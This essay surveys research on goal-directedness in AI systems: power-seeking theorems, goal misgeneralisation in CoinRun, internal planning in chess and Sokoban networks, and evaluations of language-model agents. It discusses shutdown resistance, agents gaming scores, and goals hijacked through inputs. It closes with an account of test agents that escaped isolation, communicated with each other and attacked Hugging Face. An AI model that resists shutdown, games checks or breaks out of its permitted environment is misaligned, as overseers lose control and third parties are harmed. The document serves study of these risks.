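Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that a system acts optimally. They look instead at whether changing a parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, which they call retargetability. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the system brings about an outcome in set A when its parameter is θ. The system is retargetable from A to B if some fixed way of swapping parameter settings always reverses its preference for A. In symbols, there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

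if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

So in every family of swapped settings, at least as many settings favour B as favour A. If n different permutations work and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

Retargetability requires very little of a system. In one of their examples, a parameter ranges from 1 to 6, and the player dies if the parameter is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number reverses the choice, so the system is retargetable from death to survival, even though it has no goal and predicts nothing. A system that dies for every parameter value is not retargetable, and they call it "stubborn".

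A thermostat with a dial meets the definition for some outcomes. Suppose the dial has ten positions, from 16 to 25 degrees. Let A be a room at 16 degrees and B a room at any of the other nine temperatures. Swapping 16 with any other position moves the thermostat from A to B, so nine times as many positions favour B. But this only restates the fact that most positions on the dial are not 16.

For a claim about shutdown, A has to be "unplugged an hour from now" and B "still plugged in". If someone is about to unplug the thermostat, it ends up unplugged at every dial setting, so it is stubborn. If nobody is, it stays plugged in at every setting. It then meets the definition trivially, because there is no preference for A to reverse, but it has done nothing to keep itself running.

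A system can also fail to be retargetable because it isn't capable enough. DQN, a reinforcement learning method from 2015, can't train a player to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever the rewards are. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. The player it trains stays in the first room if a key there is worth more than the sword, and leaves to get the sword if the designers swap the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive methods will generally be more retargetable. In 2022 they thought that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because no agent could learn the complicated actions needed to stay switched on against its designers' wishes, but this reason weakens as systems improve.

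Retargetability here is a property of the training process, although the trained policy is what seeks power. A frozen game-playing policy no longer has a reward setting to change, but the process that produced it did. This suggests that a language-model agent's closest equivalent to that setting is its instruction, since changing the instruction can redirect the agent to very different outcomes without retraining. The theorem would apply only if those outcomes could be swapped in the required way, and its conclusion would then hold for most instructions, not necessarily for any particular one.

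Predicting a trained system's behaviour from its training rewards is harder. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most reward settings, but only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on, which they may not do.

### Pursuing the wrong goal or just failing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a trained policy can do badly in new conditions. It may lose its skills, or it may keep them and use them to pursue the wrong goal. This distinction requires a definition of a goal that excludes some behaviour. If every behaviour pursued some goal, a policy that got stuck in a corner would have the goal of being stuck, and the two kinds of failure could not be told apart.

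They therefore use Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns a low reward in the new conditions and, on average, the agent description gives its behaviour a higher probability than the device description does. They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. Lower values in the first two numeric columns mean better predictions, as in the balloon experiments.

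| Path through the grid | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Mostly random after an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the two failures in the middle rows as intended. But the researchers generated these paths to represent each kind of behaviour, rather than taking them from a trained network, so the result shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They did not calculate the probabilities for their main experiments, and say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

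The best known of those experiments uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the player still avoided the dangers and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

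Both "get to the right" and "get to the wall" fit this behaviour, so the researchers made the wall permeable to find out which described it better. The player went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the network that predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Its predictions did not depend significantly on whether a coin was visible. So the player and the critic had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

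The wall experiment shows that a claim about a system's goal can be tested even when nobody can calculate a probability. "Get to the right" predicted something that "get to the wall" did not, and the player could have proved it wrong by stopping. The trivial utility function could never fail such a test, because it is constructed afterward to reward whatever the player did.

The evidence that the player was completely indifferent to the coin is less clear. The player missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the training, also found that the standard agent did 3.63% better than its baseline, and suggests that this may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

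More varied training largely fixes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the player pursued it much more reliably. Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level in training was enough for the player to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze, where a player trained to find cheese in one corner kept heading for that corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

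In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the player for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they reversed the proportions, the player went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. It sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying. As far as anyone could tell from its behaviour, collecting keys had become a goal, although it had been useful only as a means of opening chests.

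None of this required a planner. The CoinRun network had no memory and went directly from the current image to an action, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not show any search inside it. Thorstad objects that such examples rely on very simple systems and show far less misalignment than a catastrophe would require. This is a fair objection to using CoinRun as evidence of catastrophe, but the experiment does show that a correct reward is not enough to ensure the intended goal.

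### Which claims need a narrow definition

A safety claim can use a broad definition of "agent" if the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on properties the definition leaves out. For example, the claim that software can cause harm in conditions its designers overlooked is true of MCAS whether or not MCAS had a goal. Other claims require a narrower definition, as the table shows.

| Safety claim | What has to be true of the system | Does it apply to a thermostat? |
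|---|---|---|
| It could cause harm in conditions its designers overlooked | It senses and acts | Yes, if it controls something dangerous |
| It could competently pursue the wrong goal in new conditions | A goal predicts its behaviour there better than a simple rule does | Borderline |
| Most ways of setting it would lead it to keep power | Its setting can redirect it to outcomes it can reach only by keeping power | No |
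| It will resist shutdown although nobody programmed it to | It foresees the shutdown and picks actions by their effect on its goal | No |
| It will try to disempower humanity | It also cares too little about people for that to stop it | No |

The thermostat is borderline in the second row because, once someone has rewired its heater, the goal of making the room cold predicts its behaviour about as well as its rule does. Calling this a wrong goal adds little, since the rule is just as short and also explains what went wrong. In CoinRun, by contrast, "get to the right" is far shorter than a description of the network, and it still predicted the agent's behaviour correctly when the wall gave way.

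The third row differs from the fourth, though the two are easy to confuse. Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't require a planner, but it describes a tendency across many settings. Predicting what one system will do at one setting still requires knowing what that system is aiming at and whether it can foresee being switched off.

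## Whether a purely reactive system could do what is feared

The instrumental convergence argument predicts resistance to shutdown only from systems that foresee being switched off. But a system can compute the same agent function as a planner without planning, as the reflex vacuum cleaner does. A purely reactive system, with no internal goal or search, might therefore guard its plug or copy itself as a planner would. If such systems are possible in practice, a safety rule that covers only planners would miss them.

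### The table that plays like a planner

A purely reactive system could in principle do what is feared. One could record what a capable planner would do after every possible history of inputs and store the answers in a table. A system that only looked up its actions in this table would predict nothing, but it would jam its off switch whenever the planner would have.

Nobody could build such a table for an interesting world. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would need 10^150 rows, which would take over 10^70 universes like ours to store even with one row on every atom. Someone would also have to run the planner to fill in each row, so the planning would still take place before anyone used the table.

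A program that fits on a real computer has to handle situations nobody stored, so it has to compress the table by using regularities. The rule "Don't leave the queen where a pawn can take it" replaces an enormous number of rows. Some regularities concern only the current position, such as the rule that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed. A procedure that works out what will happen next also compresses the table very efficiently. We can't infer from the need for compression which of these a program uses, because a large collection of rules of thumb is also far smaller than the table.

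### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without searching through future positions. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for roughly 530 million positions and, at 50 milliseconds per move, took the equivalent of about 24 years on one machine. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest has 270 million parameters, or one for every 57 estimates.

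To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers.

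The ratings in this table come from a tournament between programs and aren't comparable with ratings against people.

| Program | Searches while playing | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
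| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still helps a lot. It adds 566 rating points to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. By the usual rating formula, its expected score against that version is about 8.5%. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close this gap, and they warn that the programs differ in their training and inputs.

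Some of the network's failures are typical of a reflex agent. Its input includes almost none of the game's history, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which leads to a draw. When it is winning easily, many moves get the top score, and it may switch between ways of winning without completing any. To deal with this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play whichever of the five best moves Stockfish ranked highest, provided that all five scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The program therefore relied on a planner in some positions that required carrying out a plan.

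It doesn't simulate what follows a move, but it isn't a pure reflex agent either, because it compares moves by their predicted results. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to output Stockfish's top move directly, which is closer to a reflex. These networks solved 65.7% of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for small networks that scored every move. However, most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data.

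Other networks play well without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes one that recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out, and found the only move that draws. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a newer Leela network used without search won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100.

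### Look-ahead inside a chess network

"Without search" means only that the program around the network does not search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the computation inside Leela's policy network, which turns a position into a probability for each legal move in one pass.

They needed positions that rules of thumb would not solve, so they kept only puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. That left about 22,500 of the original 900,000 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chose the knight move because that move looked like other good knight moves, the square h4 should not matter much to the choice.

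The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square, in one layer, with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this in the tenth layer to the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. They repeated the test on every other square except the one where the first move lands and the one they had altered. The most sensitive of these in each puzzle gave an average fall of only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

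Jenner and colleagues also blocked the flow of information between squares. One component often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other components connect squares that a particular piece can move between. Stopping these from passing on the consequences of the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A simple classifier could predict the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

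This is good evidence that the network uses information about a later move when it chooses the first one. The evidence applies to unusually hard puzzles, many of which begin with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker when Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

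Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles and concludes that look-ahead still works there, but preferences learned in training override it. Someone who finds look-ahead inside a network therefore can't assume that it explains any particular action.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

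Leela's network learned from the results of searches by an earlier version, so it may have picked up look-ahead by imitation. Researchers have also found plans in a network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban without a planner to imitate. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

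The network, called a DRC, has a memory and does several rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure, and it learned from rewards alone. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal state which way it would later push a box off each square, and from which direction it would step onto each square. Together, these predictions form routes across the board. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and become more accurate if the network has extra time before it moves.

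Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes affect what the network does by building levels with a short solution, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They edited the network's internal state to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long route. When they edited the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of the same size. For levels in which a box had to take the longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

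Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which produces several plans and selects the one with the highest predicted value. On hard levels, they edited the direction in which the network planned to push a box, and the box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted any success that didn't obviously ruin the level. They could not find where the network stored the value of each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it had plans but did not search.

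Some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion after examining the network's connections. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report these interventions:

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 channels that hold routes had stored from earlier steps | Share of levels solved falls by 57.6% |
| Do the same to the 37 other channels | Falls by 10.5% |
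| Do the same to 37 randomly chosen route channels | Falls by 41.3% |
| Remove the connections through which a stronger route suppresses a weaker one | Both routes stay active |
| Strengthen the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 | The network solves a 40-by-40 level after training only on 10-by-10 ones |

The connections that extend routes also encode where a push in each direction leads, which is part of a model of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, meaning that it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents.

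This depends on treating the strength of a route as its value. The network lost a little reward for every step in training, so shorter routes were better, but a route's strength doesn't reflect its length. The network tends to select shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Someone who requires an optimiser to calculate which plan is better might not count the network as one, though it usually selects the better plan anyway.

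### What a general agent has to know about its world

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to it without representing it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is wrong for agents that can reach enough different goals. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and rules that never change
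- the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act randomly
- the agent takes a goal as an input, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences
- for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

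|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ), for n greater than 1.

If P is ½ and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with up to 11 subgoals and 0.024 for goals with up to 1,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate, the error for goals with up to 1,001 subgoals is at most 0.07. So an agent that handles long goals even moderately well must contain quite an accurate model.

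The proof uses the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the mouse on the ice, which ends up where it chose with probability 0.75, will make 20 attempts to go right. A tester gives it the goal "either at most k attempts succeed or more than k do", and its first action commits it to one option. When k is 14, "more than 14" is the better choice, with probability 0.62. When k is 15, "at most 15" is better, with probability 0.59. A mouse that always makes the better choice therefore switches to "at most k" when k reaches 15, so the tester can estimate the probability as 15/20 = 0.75 without looking inside the mouse. A mouse that sometimes makes the worse choice may switch a little too early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

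The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If the goal has to be reached immediately after the first action, the agent only needs to choose the action most likely to work, and the same choice can be right for many different probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that is optimal whatever the value of P, so we can learn nothing about P from its choices.

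Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that a general agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, so it doesn't show that such an agent plans. The proof relies only on behaviour, so a huge table with a row for every goal and history would also contain a model. A reflex agent can therefore satisfy the theorem if its rules somehow include the consequences of its actions. This is still an important restriction, because a system can't be very general without that information.

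It is less clear how many real systems the theorem covers. Leela and the Sokoban player each pursue one fixed objective, while the theorem concerns agents that accept many. No real agent does well at every goal, either. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the model with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act randomly or can't see the whole state, and requires success at far fewer goals. The version for random agents requires δ below ½.

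### The lander that heads for red ground

For some kinds of harm, it may not matter whether a system looks ahead. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett (2020) imagines an agent that sorts its situation into one of several cases and carries out the response listed for that case. His example is a program that learns to land a spacecraft on the moon. Two flags mark the landing pad, but in training the pad is also always painted red, and the program learns to rely on the colour. If there is red ground to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. It has similar rules for red ground to the right and directly below.

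If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the program will steer competently into the crater, even though it isn't searching for anything and its three rules contain no objective. Barnett points out that saying the program is mistaken about where the pad is treats it too much like a person, and that we could equally well say its goals conflict with ours. A commenter replies that saying it has different goals probably has the same problem. Barnett adds that more information about the world wouldn't necessarily correct the program, because it has located the red ground accurately.

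A program this simple isn't much of a threat, so Barnett lets each response call a powerful subroutine, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. The subroutines could run searches, but the outer program would still choose between them by fixed rules. He argues that such an agent could be highly competent and still fail like the lander.

One commenter, apparently Hubinger, replies that this is just optimisation with an objective that depends on the case, which fits his framework. Barnett answers with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent a strange objective that this person maximises, but describing the instructions is simpler. Barnett thinks the difference matters for inspection, because a tool that looks for a search and its objective might miss the faulty rule. The commenter also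 says that a fixed list of cases is easy to interpret, and that a harder problem would be an objective that the system's own optimisation keeps changing.

According to the same reply, simple systems can fail as the lander does, but optimisation is probably necessary for abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. This is the more important disagreement. Barnett is right that a system can make a harmful mistake without search. The CoinRun player that ran past the coin is a real example of a similar failure, with no demonstrated search. But the lander would not find a new way down if a boulder blocked its approach. Once Barnett adds the subroutines, some of the agent's competence may come from search even though its mistake doesn't. His example is a good reason to inspect the rules around a search as well as the search itself, but it doesn't show that a system without search could be as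 capable.

Opinions differ on whether training would produce internal search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses computing power and memory that a network with a fixed budget could spend on a better direct policy. The argument doesn't rule out other forms of goal-directed behaviour. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* claims that any system with useful superhuman abilities must have some model of why its actions lead to certain outcomes and must choose actions because of those outcomes, since it couldn't otherwise deal with new obstacles.

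The evidence from game-playing networks gives each side some support. Leela's network plays very well in a single pass, as the first argument would suggest. But it also represents later moves, and it plays much better when a real search is added. The Sokoban network developed something close to search even with a fixed amount of computation. Neither network is superhuman at anything useful outside its game, so this evidence can't confirm Gillen's claim.

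### Reflex agents that plan inside

Russell and Norvig's categories describe a program's design, and designers of hand-written programs know whether they included a planner. A trained network's design doesn't show whether the network learned to plan. The Sokoban network would look like a model-based reflex agent in a diagram of its parts, because it has a memory and no planning module, yet it forms routes and acts on them. The same may be true of the frozen game-playing policy, so we can't classify it without examining its internal computation.

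This doesn't make either network dangerous. Like AlphaZero, they represent only a board, so they can't foresee anyone switching them off.

A reflex agent could still resist shutdown if training had rewarded resistance. If blocking a particular off switch led to higher scores in training, a network could learn to block that switch whenever it saw it. Building it without the ability to plan wouldn't prevent this. But such a network should fail when the switch looks different or blocking it requires a new method, whereas a planner might succeed. A purely reactive system could therefore probably do some of what is feared in conditions similar to its training, but it is unclear how far its behaviour would extend beyond them.

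A version of Sokoban could test this. Researchers could add a switch that ends the level early unless the player blocks it with a box, and train a network on levels where one simple push is enough. They would then test it on levels where blocking the switch takes a long and unfamiliar sequence of pushes. If it succeeded, they could erase the routes stored in its memory, as Taufeeque and colleagues did. If it then failed on the unfamiliar levels but still blocked the switch on the simple ones, that would suggest that the simple response was a reflex and the unfamiliar one required a plan. If it kept succeeding on both, the kind of planning these researchers have found would be a poor guide to which systems resist being stopped.

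## How goal-directed present language-model systems are

Training gives a chess or Sokoban network a single objective, but a language model can take on a new one with every message. How far it can pursue that objective depends largely on the software around it, so the same model can be close to a reflex agent in one product and look like a planner in another.

### From one reply to a long task

Developers turn a chatbot that answers one message into an agent with tools by adding a program, often called a scaffold, that runs the model in a loop. The scaffold carries out each command or search in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when the run reaches a limit. Some scaffolds also save notes for later tasks.

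The loop lets the model respond to the results of its earlier actions. It also keeps the user's goal in the text the model reads, so one sentence can influence hundreds of commands. None of Russell and Norvig's agent types describes these arrangements exactly.

| Arrangement | Closest textbook type | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answers one message | Simple reflex agent | Nobody wrote its rules, and it may work through consequences in text before it answers |
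| Continues a conversation | Model-based reflex agent | Its memory is a transcript, which the model has to interpret again for each reply |
| Uses tools in a loop | Goal-based agent | The goal is only part of the input, and nothing forces the model to compare predicted outcomes |
| Also keeps notes between tasks | Learning agent | It has no separate critic that scores results against a fixed standard |

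The third row matters most for safety. In the textbook's planning taxi, the destination is a separate part of the program that other text can't change. A language-model agent reads its goal alongside search results, error messages and notes from other programs, any of which might redirect it. The agent may choose a command because it predicts what the command will do, or because that command usually followed similar errors in its training data.

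In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that adding memory, tools and a feedback loop to a model doesn't by itself produce an agent. Most current systems start work only when a request, a schedule or some other event triggers them, though they can then take many steps. Ferreira wants a system that also judges whether anything needs doing. For example, a personal assistant might pick up an alarm from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a warning that the user hasn't moved for hours. The signals alone don't determine which should come first.

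Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical, but it is reasonable to want this kind of judgement from an assistant. This judgement is less relevant to resisting shutdown, because a system that waits for instructions could still block an off switch once it has started a task.

### Separating effort from ability

A model may do a task badly because it can't do better, or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the difference. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

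GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A model that does no better than random choice scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, doesn't account for what a system can do.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 9, 8 and 6 cm high. The possible towers are 17, 15 and 14 cm high, so random choice averages 15.33 cm. When estimating heights is the model's only task, its estimates are good enough to produce towers averaging 16.8 cm. If its actual towers average 16.2 cm, its score is

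(16.2 − 15.33) / (16.8 − 15.33) ≈ 0.59.

A less capable model might also build towers averaging 16.2 cm, but it scores 1 if its best estimates would not let it build any higher. The two models perform equally well, but the first scores lower because it left some of its ability unused.

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks. They separately tested each ability a task required, then simulated how well a model with those abilities should do on the task.

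| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
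| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

The models could measure each block any number of times. The typical error in a reading was 10% of the block's height, so a model that measured a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block once each would get their order wrong about 20% of the time. Averaging four readings of each block would reduce this to about 5%, and averaging ten would reduce it to about 0.4%.

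The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but instead built a poor pair of towers.

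Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both came very close to 1 on the plan-and-execute task, although neither solved it perfectly. They seemed to score slightly below 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the difference was too small to be certain. The two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was their only task, but they did no better than the others at planning and building together, so they got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

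Unwillingness is only one possible explanation for this gap. Another is that models do worse as the text they have to read gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by taking the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they faced the whole task at once, so the length of the text can't be the main reason. A third possible explanation is that the models didn't know how to combine the steps. But judging by the logs, they nearly always had the right approach, though the researchers had to remind them that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

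Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model could then score poorly on the towers because it is pursuing brevity rather than the goal it was given. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and say that they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. This gap is important for safety because people often fear that a system will pursue some other goal.

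Prompts had a limited effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even the improved towers were far from what its abilities allowed.

A score of 1 isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require people to pursue their goals only partially. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. They think an AI system would use unsafe means to pursue a long-term goal only if it were excessively goal-directed.

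### Looking for distractions and plans

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a test in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B received a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on one familiar layout.

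The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that didn't follow a shortest path, 75% were towards the key. These results show what drew the model away from its goal, which a single score would not, but they don't explain why. The model may have learned from descriptions of games that keys are usually worth having, in which case picking up the key would be a habit and not a goal of its own.

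The researchers also trained classifiers that could recover, from the model's internal numbers, a rough map of where the model and the goal were and some of the moves the model would make later. After the model reasoned in writing, its internal numbers held less about the overall layout and later moves and more about the next move. The model's actions broadly fitted the map. The map helps separate errors of ability from errors of aim, since a move in the wrong direction may make sense if the model has misjudged where the goal is. But a classifier can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose a move.

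### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the method in 2025, timed human experts on a range of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model is expected to complete with a 50% success rate. For o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, it was about 110 minutes.

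Later models can complete much longer tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

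The 80% column matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is only four minutes longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added the warning in May 2026, when it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its chart. Estimates near 16 hours are also very uncertain, as the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows.

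A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

Long tasks require something like persistence. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. An agent that forgot what it was trying to achieve would fail. In its original paper, METR attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

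But a time horizon measures only what an agent achieves, without comparing that with what it is able to achieve. A very able agent that cuts corners could have the same horizon as a less able one that does its best. For example, in METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed results show that GPT-5 could do those tasks, but not whether its failures were due to bad luck, a mistake or a lack of effort.

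A long task also doesn't necessarily require planning far ahead. An agent could complete a 12-hour debugging task by repeatedly fixing the next visible error. The length of the tasks an agent can complete therefore doesn't establish how far ahead it plans, which Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting to make AI agents safer.

Cheating also complicates the measurement. METR looks for runs in which an agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescores them if necessary. An agent that strongly pursued a passing score might therefore get a shorter time horizon than one that did the task.

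### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were aiming at

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. ExploitGym's designers estimate that they accidentally made 30–40% of the exercises impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

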